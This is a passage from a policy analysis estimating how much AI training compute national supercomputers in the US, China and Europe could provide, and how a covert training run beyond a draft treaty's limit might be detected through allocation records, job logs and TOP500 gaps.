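A million node-hours on Frontier then come to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the treaty would allow for one run. On Aurora, they would come to 1.5 to 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An ordinary INCITE award is therefore big enough for a run the treaty would forbid. A 2026 award gives a University of Michigan team a million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) for materials science, though the team may well split this time among many smaller runs. Matching the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 34 million node-hours on Frontier, or 17 times the top of INCITE's usual range.

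In Europe, the EU and its member states buy many of the largest machines together through EuroHPC. EuroHPC distributes the EU's share of the time, which is half in LUMI's case, and the host country or a group of partner countries distributes the rest. EuroHPC has had separate access modes for benchmarking, software development, regular projects and "extreme scale" projects, which need a large part of one of the biggest machines. In 2025 it added three modes for AI developers: "playground" access with 5,000 GPU-hours, "fast lane" with up to 50,000, and "large scale" with more than that, for up to a year. At 30% utilisation on GH200 chips, a training run that reached the draft treaty's limit would need about 940,000 GPU-hours. The fast-lane maximum is only 5% of that, so only a large-scale or extreme-scale award could cover the run.

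Chinese centres publish much less about who gets their time. The national centres serve companies and local governments as well as universities, but there seems to be no public list of awards like INCITE's. The best evidence comes from the atomic-force tests described earlier, which used all of LineShine for about three hours and all of CNIS for a little over one. So Chinese centres will clear a whole machine for a short test, but it is unknown whether they would do so for weeks.

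### The queue and the 12-hour limit

An award doesn't reserve any nodes. The team submits jobs to a queue, and on Frontier the queue favours big ones, because the DOE wants the machine used for work that smaller computers cannot do. The rules in OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* are:

| Nodes requested | Longest job | Head start in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 5,645 to 9,472 | 12 hours | 8 days |
| 1,882 to 5,644 | 12 hours | 4 days |
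| 184 to 1,881 | 12 hours | none |
| 92 to 183 | 6 hours | none |
| 1 to 91 | 2 hours | none |

A job's priority grows with waiting time, and a job on 6,000 nodes starts as if it had already waited eight days. A separate queue lets jobs run for up to 24 hours, but only if they use 64 nodes or fewer.

The 12-hour job limit wastes little of a training run's machine time. Users can tell the scheduler to start each job when the previous one ends. If loading the last checkpoint takes 15 minutes, it uses 2% of a 12-hour job. Waiting for nodes between jobs delays the run but uses no node-hours.

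A project that has used all its awarded node-hours can still run jobs, but they are queued as if it had submitted them 30 days later. Once it passes 125% of its award, the delay rises to a year. Projects can also ask OLCF to reserve nodes for a fixed period. OLCF counts the whole period against the project's award and cancels the reservation if more than half of the nodes are idle for over 30 minutes.

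### A language model trained in 21 segments

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete training run under these conditions, for the recurrent-depth model mentioned earlier. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and runs its repeated layers about 32 times on average. The team trained it on 4,096 GCDs (512 nodes, or 5% of Frontier), a size they chose to suit the scheduling.

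The run consisted of 21 segments of up to 12 hours each, mostly in early December 2024. It used at most 252 hours, or 129,000 node-hours, about a quarter of the smallest usual INCITE award. Training on 795 billion tokens at 1 to 1.2 million per second takes 184 to 221 hours, or 73–88% of that maximum. Starting up and saving checkpoints probably took some of the remaining time, and some segments may have been shorter than 12 hours.

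Two earlier attempts failed. In the first, the model's internal representations became identical for every token in a text, and it soon stopped improving. In the second, the model learned to ignore the results of its earlier passes, so it did no better with 32 passes than with one. The third attempt worked after the team changed how the model rescales numbers between layers and cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to a tenth of its previous value. Small tests had not revealed either problem. A state that planned a single run of a new design would need spare machine time for failed attempts like these.

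The team also ran into the network hangs described earlier when it used more than 128 to 256 nodes. After much trial and error, it stopped them by writing its own routine for combining results, which sent data between nodes only in pieces of exactly 64 megabytes.

Each GCD ran at 52 to 64 teraflops, or 27–33% of peak, depending on which nodes the scheduler assigned. When the model ran on a single node, each GCD reached 109 teraflops. (The paper gives the total as 212 to 262 exaflops, which must mean petaflops, because Frontier's entire 16-bit peak is 14.7 exaflops.) The largest FORGE model reached only 18% of peak. This run did better partly because its model reuses the same layers, so it does a lot of arithmetic with few parameters and the GCDs have less data to exchange. At the reported speeds, the run used about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of the draft treaty's limit.

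A training run does not need a continuous block of machine time. Most teams lower the learning rate gradually towards a planned end, but Geiping and colleagues held it constant after a short warm-up, so they could add another segment of training whenever nodes became available. A machine could therefore have done a training run even if it was busy with other work for part of the year.

### Failures, checkpoints and maintenance

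Hardware failures would interrupt the run more often if it used more of the machine. In 2022, OLCF's program director, Justin Whitt, said that a system of Frontier's size goes hours between failures, not days. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours.

A run's failure rate is roughly proportional to the number of nodes it uses. If something on Frontier fails every four hours, a run on 512 nodes will have a failure about every 75 hours. At that rate, Geiping and colleagues would have had two or three failures in their run, which fits their report of no notable interruptions.

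Each failure costs half a checkpoint interval on average plus the restart, and saving checkpoints takes time too. When the losses are small, their total is approximately

share of time lost = c/t + (t/2 + r)/M

where *t* is the time between checkpoints, *c* the time that training stops for each one, *r* the time to restart and *M* the average time between failures. Suppose a checkpoint costs one minute and a restart 15. With a failure every four hours and a checkpoint every 30 minutes, the loss is 1/30 + (15 + 15)/240, or about 16%. Other combinations give:

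| Time between checkpoints | Failure every 24 hours | Every 8 hours | Every 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 16% | 32% |

The Young–Daly formula from the Apertus run gives a best interval between checkpoints of 54 minutes if failures come every 24 hours, and 22 minutes if they come every four hours. A well-chosen interval saves a good deal of time, but it does not shorten restarts. If each restart took an hour instead of 15 minutes, a run with a failure every four hours would lose another 19% of its time. Start-up can take that long on a badly configured machine, so the software work described earlier also affects how much of an award goes to training.

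One minute per checkpoint is realistic only with fast storage. A full checkpoint for a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 5 terabytes, so saving it in a minute would require writing more than 80 gigabytes per second. The largest centres have storage this fast, though other users share it.

Even a user with a whole machine loses some time to maintenance. Lux, the new Oak Ridge machine, has just over 500 nodes, which would provide 4.4 million node-hours if they ran all year. OLCF offers 3.5 million, about 80%. The difference presumably covers maintenance, repairs and gaps between jobs. Frontier's figures are consistent with this. If ALCC's 20 million node-hours are its maximum share, 30% of the available time, the total is 67 million a year, again about 80% of what the nodes could provide running nonstop. An estimate of what a government could do with a machine in a year should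 therefore count only about 80% of its potential node-hours.

### Lucie 7B and the meaning of GPU-hours

The French model Lucie 7B, trained with an ordinary national award, used 574,564 GPU-hours on a part of Jean Zay with 1,456 H100s. That is 5% of the roughly 11.4 million GPU-hours users get from those chips in a year. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* puts the yearly capacity at up to 12.75 million, which would make Lucie's share 4.5%, but that capacity figure counts every hour of the year for all 1,456 chips.

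The 5% is an average over a whole year. The work lasted about three months, and while it ran, it used about 18% of the chips' time, equivalent to about 260 H100s running without a break.

GPU-hours are also a poor measure of training compute. Lucie has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.3 trillion tokens, including repeated passes. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 9.7 × 10²² FLOP, only about 5% of what the chips could have done at peak speed in 574,564 GPU-hours. Either the software was slow or the GPU-hour total includes tests, failed jobs and other work besides the main run. An analyst who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed that Lucie reached 30% of peak speed, as Apertus did, would overestimate its training compute by a factor of six.

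Lucie was small because it got only a small share of the machine. At 20% utilisation, the same chips could do about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the 11.4 million chip-hours that users get each year, which is eight times the draft treaty's limit.

### Would the rules stop a government?

Allocation rules would probably stop a research team from secretly training a very large model on a shared machine, but they would hardly slow down the government that owns it, because the computing centre can change the rules at the government's request.

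Centres already make exceptions for ordinary users. According to the Frontier guide, users who need higher priority or longer jobs can write to the help desk, and the Swiss centre CSCS extended its time limit for Apertus. The limits also differ between machines. An archived 2008 *Scheduling Policy* for Jaguar, an earlier Oak Ridge machine, let the largest jobs run for 24 hours and allowed the centre to reserve a minimum share of the machine for them, for example 80% a month.

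Governments have redirected supercomputers openly and quickly. In March 2020, the White House, the DOE, IBM and other partners set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. Its members donated time on their machines, including Summit, and a panel reviewed short proposals within days instead of months. In Japan, RIKEN opened part of Fugaku to COVID-19 research about a year before regular service began. The normal rules still provide for emergencies. DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information* lists responding to national emergencies among the purposes of ALCC. The EU's 2021 regulation on EuroHPC lets the EU claim time for emergencies and for cases it considers essential to its security and defence.

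But the pandemic is weak evidence about secret training, because the projects were public and popular. Scientists who had to wait longer for their own jobs knew why. Keeping most of a machine busy for months without an explanation would be much harder.

The US government reserved half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year from the start for the Genesis Mission, which it set up in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The other half is for paying users, including AMD. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* gives October 2026 as the expected date for the first funded projects. According to Tom's Hardware, the executive order behind the mission explicitly includes training scientific foundation models. Because Lux is new, the reservation took no time away from existing users.

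The government's half of Lux comes to 1.75 million node-hours a year, compared with 67 million on Frontier, but a Lux node has 13 times the peak 16-bit performance of a Frontier node. If training on Lux also reached 20% utilisation, the government's half would provide 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, two thirds of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

El Capitan's move to classified work is the closest precedent for a covert program. The DOE bought the machine for nuclear weapons research, so Livermore had always planned to close it to outside physicists after they had used it briefly. After such a move, a machine has no outside users who could notice a change and few publications to compare with its capacity. But El Capitan's move was public, so other countries know where the machine is and roughly what it can do.

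A machine with several owners would be harder to take over quietly. LUMI, in Finland, belongs partly to EuroHPC and partly to a group of European countries, each with a share of the computing time. If Finland took over the machine for a secret run, researchers in all those countries would lose access.

### Signs of diversion at a shared centre

A diversion's visibility would depend mostly on its size. At 20% utilisation, a run that just reached the draft treaty's limit would need about 900,000 node-hours on Frontier, or 1.4% of a year's available time. No other user would notice the loss. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need half the year's available time, almost as much as all INCITE projects on the machine receive combined.

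National supercomputers have little idle time for a large training run. Jean Zay's GPUs are busy 85–94% of the time, so a large new project there would have to displace others. On Frontier, a run that size would displace dozens of projects, some with foreign members who would have no reason to keep quiet about it.

| Source of evidence | What a large diversion would probably leave | Main weakness |
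|---|---|---|
| Displaced users | Longer queues, smaller awards, unexplained reservations or closures | A small run displaces almost no one |
| Staff | Knowledge of special limits, unusual storage needs and repeated large restarts | They may be sworn to secrecy |
| Job records | Long chains of jobs of the same size from one project | Some simulations look the same, and the owner controls the records |
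| Publications | A large award with no papers or reports | Paid and classified projects need not publish |

A covert training run would be hard to hide from a centre's staff. INCITE assigns each project its own scientific and technical support, and the people who run the network and the disks can see who the heavy users are, even if they don't know what the jobs are for. A government could replace these people with cleared staff, but the change would be noticeable at an open centre.

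Job records are the most precise of these sources. Frontier's scheduler stores each job's project, start and end times and list of nodes, and OLCF gives projects weekly summaries of their use by job size. A training run would typically appear as weeks of jobs with the same number of nodes, each running close to the time limit. This pattern doesn't prove that the jobs were training, because a long climate simulation can look much the same and the scheduler doesn't count operations. The summaries also leave out jobs that end in a system failure without a final record, so the original logs are better evidence. If the owner deleted or changed the logs, the centre's users could partly contradict it, because the scheduler lets them list other people's jobs.

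Missing publications are also evidence, but they take longer to notice. INCITE publishes a description of every project, expects periodic reports, and requires users to acknowledge the program in their papers. A project that used a million node-hours and had published nothing two years later would deserve a closer look. This check would not work for the paid half of Lux, where companies may keep their results private, or for Chinese centres that don't publish their awards.

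## Finding machines that the TOP500 leaves out

None of this evidence would help verifiers who did not know that the machine existed, and many large machines are missing from the TOP500. Owners submit their own results through a form on TOP500's *Submit Results* page, and no one can make them do so. According to The Next Platform (2025), China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois stay off the list, even if they run HPL to test new machines.

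Getting a machine listed takes up some of its time. LineShine's HPL run had 37.6 million unknowns (n), according to TOP500. A run takes about ⅔n³ operations, so at 2.198 exaflops this one lasted about four and a half hours. The table of coefficients filled 11 petabytes, most of the machine's memory, so no one else could have used the machine during the run. Tuning usually takes several more attempts. But a few days is little time for a machine that runs for years, so the lost time hardly explains why a national flagship is missing.

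Disclosure is probably the bigger deterrent, because an entry names the site as well as the hardware. TOP500 also reserves the right to verify results independently. Under the rules in R&D World's *Call for participation in the 46th TOP500 list*, the list's editors contact the sites of a random sample of systems to check the details.

### Old machines and commercial machines

A machine can drop off the TOP500 when newer ones overtake it or when its owner retires or withdraws it. These machines are easy to trace because the old lists remain public. Overtaken machines are usually too small to matter. A machine needed 2.857 petaflops to make the November 2026 list, according to ServerNews (2026), and 67 GH200s would reach that at JUPITER's HPL speed per chip.

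Commercial machines are a far larger gap in the list. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* noted in June 2025 that the systems of xAI and OpenAI were missing. The 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 15.8 million H100-equivalents, according to ITPro, or about 350 times El Capitan's. Verifiers would have to watch these sites too, but an analyst should keep them out of the total for national supercomputers.

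### China's withdrawal and return

In November 2019, China had 228 of the 500 systems on the list and the United States had 117. Six years later China had 40, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* (2025), a polemical Swedish article on the list's omissions. In November 2026 it had 18, which put it seventh among countries. The count fell because Chinese owners submitted few new machines while the performance needed to make the list rose above that of their old ones, so the decline doesn't show that China switched off its supercomputers.

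Many of the old entries were of little use for training anyway. For example, several clusters near the bottom of the June 2025 list belong to "Service Provider T", an unnamed Chinese company, and have ordinary Intel CPUs joined by Ethernet, with no accelerators (TOP500, 2025).

Sources disagree about when China began withdrawing from the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026) dates the last Chinese HPL result to 2019, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) describes LineShine as a return after three years. The sources may be counting different things, since smaller Chinese systems could have entered the list after China stopped submitting its flagships.

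The likely reason is American trade restrictions. The United States had put Sugon, a supercomputer maker, and the Sunway centre in Wuxi on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. According to Tom's Hardware, Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit results. A Chinese analyst in Global Times' *China's supercomputer returns to top of global ranking* (2026) also attributes the earlier restraint to sanctions and caution about disclosure.

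Two exascale machines from this period, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known through papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for large scientific computations. Elektroniktidningen reports 1.3 exaflops on HPL for each, which would put them fourth and fifth on the November 2026 list. Notebookcheck repeats a rumour of 2.05 exaflops for Tianhe-3. If Tianhe-3's chips run 16-bit arithmetic four times as fast as FP64, as OceanLight's do, its 16-bit peak is roughly 5 to 8 exaflops, or 5,300 to 8,300 H100-equivalents. This range is uncertain because it is based on a press figure, a rumour and an assumed ratio.

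LineShine stayed off the list until June 2026, although its entry gives 2025 as the year of installation. Its owner had less to lose by disclosing it, because the machine uses Chinese-designed chips and, according to Tom's Hardware, reportedly received no public funding. China still does not list everything, however. TOP500 notes on the November list that "no other big system from China was reported".

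The November list includes one new Chinese system of interest, CTyun HPC. ServerNews describes it as a cloud platform owned by China Telecom, with CPUs from Hygon and accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese companies. No new system with Hygon chips had entered the list since November 2018. The entry shows that a state-owned company is now willing to list a machine built from Chinese chips. It is weak evidence about the national laboratories, because they have less need than a cloud provider to use a TOP500 entry as advertising.

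### Is CNIS listed under another name?

The whole of CNIS, which became known through the April 2026 paper on models of atomic forces, is almost certainly not on the list under another name. According to the paper, CNIS has 45,056 accelerators, each with an FP64 peak of 32.7 teraflops, for a total of 1.47 exaflops. Alps, in tenth place, scores 435 petaflops on HPL, so CNIS would be in the top ten if it reached even 30% of its peak. Aurora reaches 51% of its peak and LineShine reaches 80%. LineShine is the only Chinese machine in the top ten.

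CNIS's owner could have listed part of it in the TOP500, but neither of the two most plausible entries matches it. CTyun's CPUs have 56 cores and run at 2.9 GHz, while CNIS's have 64 cores and run at 2.4 GHz. The other entry, the Advanced Computing System (PreE), is an older Sugon system that was still on the June list (TOP500, 2026). Its Hygon CPUs have 32 cores, and it scores 4.33 petaflops, about 0.3% of CNIS's FP64 peak.

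### Classified machines

Some governments list machines that do classified work. The TOP500 ranks El Capitan second and names its owner as the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. France's CEA, which designs French warheads, has also listed machines. The publicity may help these governments, since it shows other states that their laboratories can maintain nuclear weapons without nuclear tests.

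Intelligence agencies have less reason to publish. Public records about them mostly concern buildings and budgets, which can only put an upper limit on capacity. The US National Security Agency has a data centre in Utah with a widely reported power supply of 65 megawatts. At JUPITER's power draw per chip during HPL, that would run about 97,000 GH200s if none of it went to cooling. But the building may mainly hold storage, and the power supply alone can't show whether it does. There seems to be even less public information about Russia and China. An analyst should therefore list classified capacity as a separate unknown, because including an invented figure would make the total look more complete than it is.

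### How accurate is each method?

Scientific papers are usually the best source on an unlisted machine. LineShine can be used to test their accuracy, because the first papers about it appeared before it was listed. The 20,480 nodes in the atomic-force paper have an FP64 peak of 2.47 exaflops. The TOP500 entry two months later gave 2.736 exaflops, so an estimate based on the paper would have been 10% too low.

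The number of cabinets probably explains the gap. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) cites reports that an expansion from April to mid-June brought LineShine to 92 compute cabinets with around 47,000 CPUs, or about 256 nodes per cabinet. With exactly 256 nodes in each, the paper's 20,480 nodes would fill 80 cabinets and Lockwood's 23,552 would fill 92. The paper therefore seems to describe the machine before its expansion. The TOP500 core count implies 22,680 nodes, which is 96% of the expanded machine, perhaps because some nodes were out of service during the HPL run.

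Papers also describe smaller machines that get little press coverage. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a study of steel in nuclear reactors, gives the hardware of two:

- ORISE has 7,086 nodes with four Hygon accelerators each, and a peak of 200 petaflops. That is 7.1 teraflops per accelerator, so it must be an FP64 figure, because the paper compares the accelerators to AMD's MI60, which has an FP64 peak of 7.4. With the MI60's ratio of 4, ORISE's 16-bit peak is about 0.8 exaflops.
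- Tecorigin has 512 nodes with eight accelerators each and an FP16 peak of 1.31 exaflops.

Together they equal about 2,100 H100s, a tenth of CNIS. This method finds only machines whose users publish, so it would miss one built for secret work.

Announcements and procurement records can reveal a machine before it runs, but plans change and early reports are often wrong. Tom's Hardware's *China plans CPU-only exascale supercomputer with 47,000 domestic processors* covered LineShine under the name Lingsheng. The machine was announced with x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make, and the article described it as unlikely to be running even five years later. LineShine has Arm processors and now leads the TOP500. However, the announced number of processors was within 4% of the number implied by the list.

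A tender may also state a budget, which is harder to convert into computing power. Elektroniktidningen puts El Capitan's cost at six billion Swedish kronor, very roughly 600 million dollars, or about 13,000 dollars per H100-equivalent. A machine with LineShine's processors might cost several times as much per unit of 16-bit speed, so an estimate based on budget alone could be off by a similar factor.

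Power draw alone is also a poor guide to a machine's 16-bit peak. Based on the power draws in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), the peak per megawatt is about 1.5 exaflops for El Capitan and JUPITER, 0.6 for Frontier and 0.26 for LineShine. At those ratios, an unlisted machine drawing 30 megawatts could have a peak anywhere from 8 to 44 exaflops. Knowing the type of chip would remove most of this uncertainty.

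An analyst can estimate a site's power from the substations, cooling equipment and new buildings visible in satellite images. This adds another source of error, because equipment on a roof may be spare or may serve other computers in the building. Images work best for commercial campuses that draw hundreds of megawatts, and a national supercomputer is much smaller. LineShine has 195 compute, network and storage cabinets in total, which could fit in one large hall of an existing centre.

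In principle, an analyst could put an upper limit on the chips in a country's unlisted machines by adding up the chips it bought or made and subtracting those in known data centres. The result would be imprecise because both numbers are large and uncertain. Suppose a country acquired 2 million H100-equivalents, give or take 10%, and its known data centres hold 1.9 million. The remainder is 100,000, with an error of at least 200,000 either way, which is too large to detect a machine the size of CNIS. Smuggled chips add to the error, and a count of GPU sales would miss LineShine and OceanLight.

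Epoch AI's data are useful for commercial sites but leave large gaps elsewhere. The dataset that Pilz and colleagues analysed, which Epoch AI publishes, covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Multiplying a country's known government machines by five or ten would not correct for this, because most of the missing capacity is probably commercial and coverage differs between countries and types of owner. The 10–20% estimate also doesn't apply to Epoch AI's separate list of 96 data centres, which covers the largest known sites. A national machine's absence from both is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

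### From one paragraph to an estimate for CNIS

The earlier estimate for CNIS, a 16-bit peak of 21.2 exaflops, rests on a single paragraph on hardware in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. An analyst can check that estimate and extend it in three steps:

1. **Check the number of accelerators against a result.** The largest model trained at 1.048 exaflops, which the paper gives as 35.52% of the FP32 peak. That implies a peak of 2.95 exaflops, and 45,056 accelerators at 65.5 teraflops each have the same total. So the percentage refers to the full number of accelerators.
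2. **Check the 16-bit speed per accelerator.** The paper gives 470 teraflops. Each accelerator has 320 SIMD units, the blocks that do the arithmetic. The paper gives no clock speed, but at 1.6 GHz the FP64 and FP32 peaks come to almost exactly 64 and 128 operations per unit per cycle, round numbers that are typical of real chips. The 16-bit peak comes to 918, where one would expect 1,024. The chip may run more slowly in 16-bit work, or its true peak may be about 11% higher.
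3. **Turn speed into training compute.** At the 10–25% utilisation suggested earlier, and with 80% of the year available, CNIS could do about 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year. This is 1.4 to 3.5 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

The checks show that the paper's numbers agree with each other. The numbers could still be wrong, but the paper's figures for LineShine were close to the later TOP500 entry. Utilisation adds far more uncertainty than the count does, unless CNIS has grown since the paper appeared.

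The paper also contains clues to the unnamed maker of CNIS. It describes the host processors as "CISC-based", which probably means x86, and Tom's Hardware names only two Chinese sources of x86 chips, Zhaoxin and Hygon. Hygon also makes accelerators that run code written in AMD's HIP, which fits the ROCm-compatible software on CNIS. Sugon emerged from the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing, where most of the paper's authors work. The evidence is circumstantial, but it makes a Sugon machine with Hygon chips likely.

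### Counting one machine twice

If Sugon built CNIS, the machine may also have appeared in the news under other names. China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) reported in April that Sugon had opened a cluster for scientific AI in Zhengzhou. In July, China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) described a 100,000-card cluster called the Dawning 8000, or Dengfeng. Dawning and Sugon are the same company, so this is presumably the Sugon 8000 mentioned earlier.

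| Name | Reported in 2026 | Accelerators | 16-bit peak if all are the CNIS chip (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNIS | April | 45,056 | 21.2 |
| Sugon's Zhengzhou cluster | April | 60,000 | 28.2 |
| Dawning 8000 | July | 100,000 | 47.0 |

These could be three stages of one growing machine, now with a peak of 47 exaflops, or separate machines with a total of 96. Until better evidence appears, an analyst should enter them once, with 21 exaflops as the well-documented minimum and 47 and 96 as possibilities. The two higher figures are also based on the assumption that all the machines have the same chip, which is not confirmed in the news reports.

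Hardware details can often show that two systems are different. ORISE and CNIS both have accelerators with AMD-like software, but an ORISE node has four accelerators with 16 gigabytes of memory each, and a CNIS node has eight with 64 gigabytes each, so they cannot be the same system. Matching hardware is less conclusive, because a manufacturer can sell the same type of node to several centres. In that case the analyst also needs the site, the owner and the date the machine began operating.

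Tianhe-3 and Tianhe Xingyi may well be two machines, with 1.3 exaflops belonging to Tianhe-3 and the rumoured 2.05 to Tianhe Xingyi. Notebookcheck treats "Xingyi" as another name for Tianhe-3. But China Daily's *New-generation supercomputer unveiled* (2023) reports that the national centre in Guangzhou presented Tianhe Xingyi in December 2023, about two years after Tianhe-3 entered service according to Elektroniktidningen. If there are two machines, their combined 16-bit peak would be about 13 exaflops at the same ratio of 4, instead of 5 to 8 for one machine.

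Rough counts of secret machines can also include machines already known by name. According to Notebookcheck, Dongarra has said that China has at least three unreported exascale systems. Lockwood cites a 2021 article in HPCwire, a trade publication, that also described three, two of them operational and one delayed. The two operational ones were presumably OceanLight and Tianhe-3, and the delayed one may have been an earlier plan for what became CNIS. An analyst who has already counted those three by name would risk counting them twice by adding Dongarra's three.

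## Adding up each country's supercomputers

A national total needs a separate estimate for each machine, because the same peak speed gives more training on JUPITER than on LineShine. Each country's total here is the sum of the four-factor formula (16-bit peak × utilisation × share of the machine × seconds) over its large public machines with known peaks. The totals exclude company machines such as Eni's HPC7 and Microsoft's Eagle.

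### Inputs

| Machine | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Utilisation: low / middle / high | Basis for the utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 44.1 | 10 / 18 / 25% | assumed, from Alps |
| Aurora (US) | 29.2 | 15 / 25 / 35% | measured on a weather model |
| Frontier (US) | 14.7 | 15 / 20 / 30% | measured on language models |
| Lux (US) | 10.1 | 15 / 20 / 30% | assumed, from Frontier |
| CNIS (China) | 21.2 | 10 / 18 / 25% | assumed; only 32-bit training measured |
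| LineShine (China) | 10.9 | 10 / 15 / 20% | measured on a satellite-image model |
| OceanLight (China) | 5.7 | 10 / 15 / 20% | measured in a test of a language model |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 23.3 | 20 / 25 / 30% | assumed, from Alps |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 10.3 | 20 / 25 / 30% | measured on a complete language model |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5.4 | 20 / 25 / 30% | assumed, from Alps |
| LUMI (Finland) | 4.6 | 15 / 20 / 30% | measured on a weather model |
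| Jean Zay, H100 part (France) | 1.4 | 20 / 25 / 30% | assumed, from Alps |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 2.1 | 2 / 5 / 10% | mostly a guess |

The range around each training speed is a judgement, even where someone has measured the speed. The peak speeds are more certain. Aurora's is calculated from the 458 teraflops per GPU that Hatanpää and colleagues give, and OceanLight's from the 102,400 nodes that Guo and colleagues report.

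The share of the machine has three cases, all of them assumptions:

- An ordinary award gets 3% of a year's potential machine time. A million node-hours on Frontier is a little over 1%, Lucie 7B used about 4.5% of its part of Jean Zay, and the larger Apertus model used about 6% of Alps. An award is a fixed amount of time, so it buys the same compute whether the team spends it in 90 days or in a year.
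- Emergency priority gets half of the time that users normally receive. The US government reserved this share of Lux for the Genesis Mission. Since maintenance and repairs take about a fifth of the year, the factor in the formula is 0.4.
- The whole machine gets everything except that lost fifth, so the factor is 0.8.

Even a project given a whole machine may not get every node. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) describes a weather project that had access to about 5,200 of JUPITER's 5,884 nodes, or 88%. JUPITER was still finishing its build-up phase, so later projects may get more.

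### Frontier alone

Dongarra counts 9,408 nodes in Frontier, which gives a peak of 14.4 exaflops, slightly below the 14.7 implied by the TOP500 core count. At 22% utilisation, 90 days (7.776 million seconds) without any downtime would give

14.4 × 10¹⁸ × 0.22 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 25 times the draft treaty's limit and about two thirds of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. It would be enough to train a dense model with 300 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The run would take 20 million node-hours, about as many as the ALCC program expects to award on Frontier in a year.

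The 22% is somewhat high. It comes from AxoNN's largest speed test and includes repeated work. Without that work, the figure is 17%, close to the largest FORGE model's 18%. At 17%, the 90 days would give 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ if a fifth of that time were lost to downtime.

### China's three documented machines

LineShine, CNIS and OceanLight have a combined 16-bit peak of

10.9 + 21.2 + 5.7 = 37.8 exaflops

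or about 38,000 H100-equivalents. CNIS provides more than half of this, although it has no TOP500 entry. At 25% utilisation, all three machines running for 90 days would give

37.8 × 10¹⁸ × 0.25 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 15%, the result falls to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still slightly more than was used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If the machines are down for a fifth of the period, the two estimates fall to 5.9 × 10²⁵ and 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

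The estimate at 15% is more realistic than the one at 25%. LineShine reached 15.7% with its satellite-image model, and 25% is above the range for LineShine and OceanLight and at the top of the range for CNIS.

The table of totals leaves out three machines because no one has published training speeds for them. ORISE and Tecorigin, two smaller machines described in *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, would add about 6% to the combined peak. Tianhe-3 would add perhaps 14 to 22%.

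### The totals

The results below are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. The first number in each cell assumes middle utilisation, and the numbers in brackets assume low and high utilisation. Countries and regions with several machines have a second row for the largest machine alone.

| | One ordinary award per machine | Emergency priority, 90 days | Whole machines, 90 days | Emergency priority, one year | Whole machines, one year |
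|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) | 6.3 (3.9–8.9) | 13 (7.8–18) | 25 (16–36) | 51 (32–72) |
| El Capitan alone | – | 2.5 (1.4–3.4) | 4.9 (2.7–6.9) | 10 (5.6–14) | 20 (11–28) |
| China | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) | 2.0 (1.2–2.7) | 3.9 (2.4–5.4) | 8.0 (4.8–11) | 16 (9.5–22) |
| CNIS alone | 0.4 (0.2–0.5) | 1.2 (0.7–1.6) | 2.4 (1.3–3.3) | 4.8 (2.7–6.7) | 9.6 (5.3–13) |
| Europe | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) | 3.4 (2.7–4.2) | 6.8 (5.5–8.4) | 14 (11–17) | 28 (22–34) |
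| JUPITER alone | 0.6 (0.4–0.7) | 1.8 (1.5–2.2) | 3.6 (2.9–4.3) | 7.4 (5.9–8.8) | 15 (12–18) |
| Japan (Fugaku) | 0.01 (0.004–0.02) | 0.03 (0.01–0.07) | 0.07 (0.03–0.13) | 0.13 (0.05–0.26) | 0.26 (0.11–0.53) |

The American figure for ordinary awards excludes El Capitan, which is used for classified work and has no open awards. The draft treaty's limit is 0.1 in these units, so every total except Fugaku's exceeds it even with ordinary awards.

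The American machines have a combined peak of 98 exaflops, compared with 45 for the European ones and 38 for the Chinese. Although the European and Chinese peaks are close, Europe could do about 75% more training than China in the middle case. This is because most European machines have Nvidia chips, and the Apertus run on Alps showed the utilisation such chips can sustain over months of language-model training. If Chinese teams have reached similar utilisation without publishing it, the gap would almost disappear.

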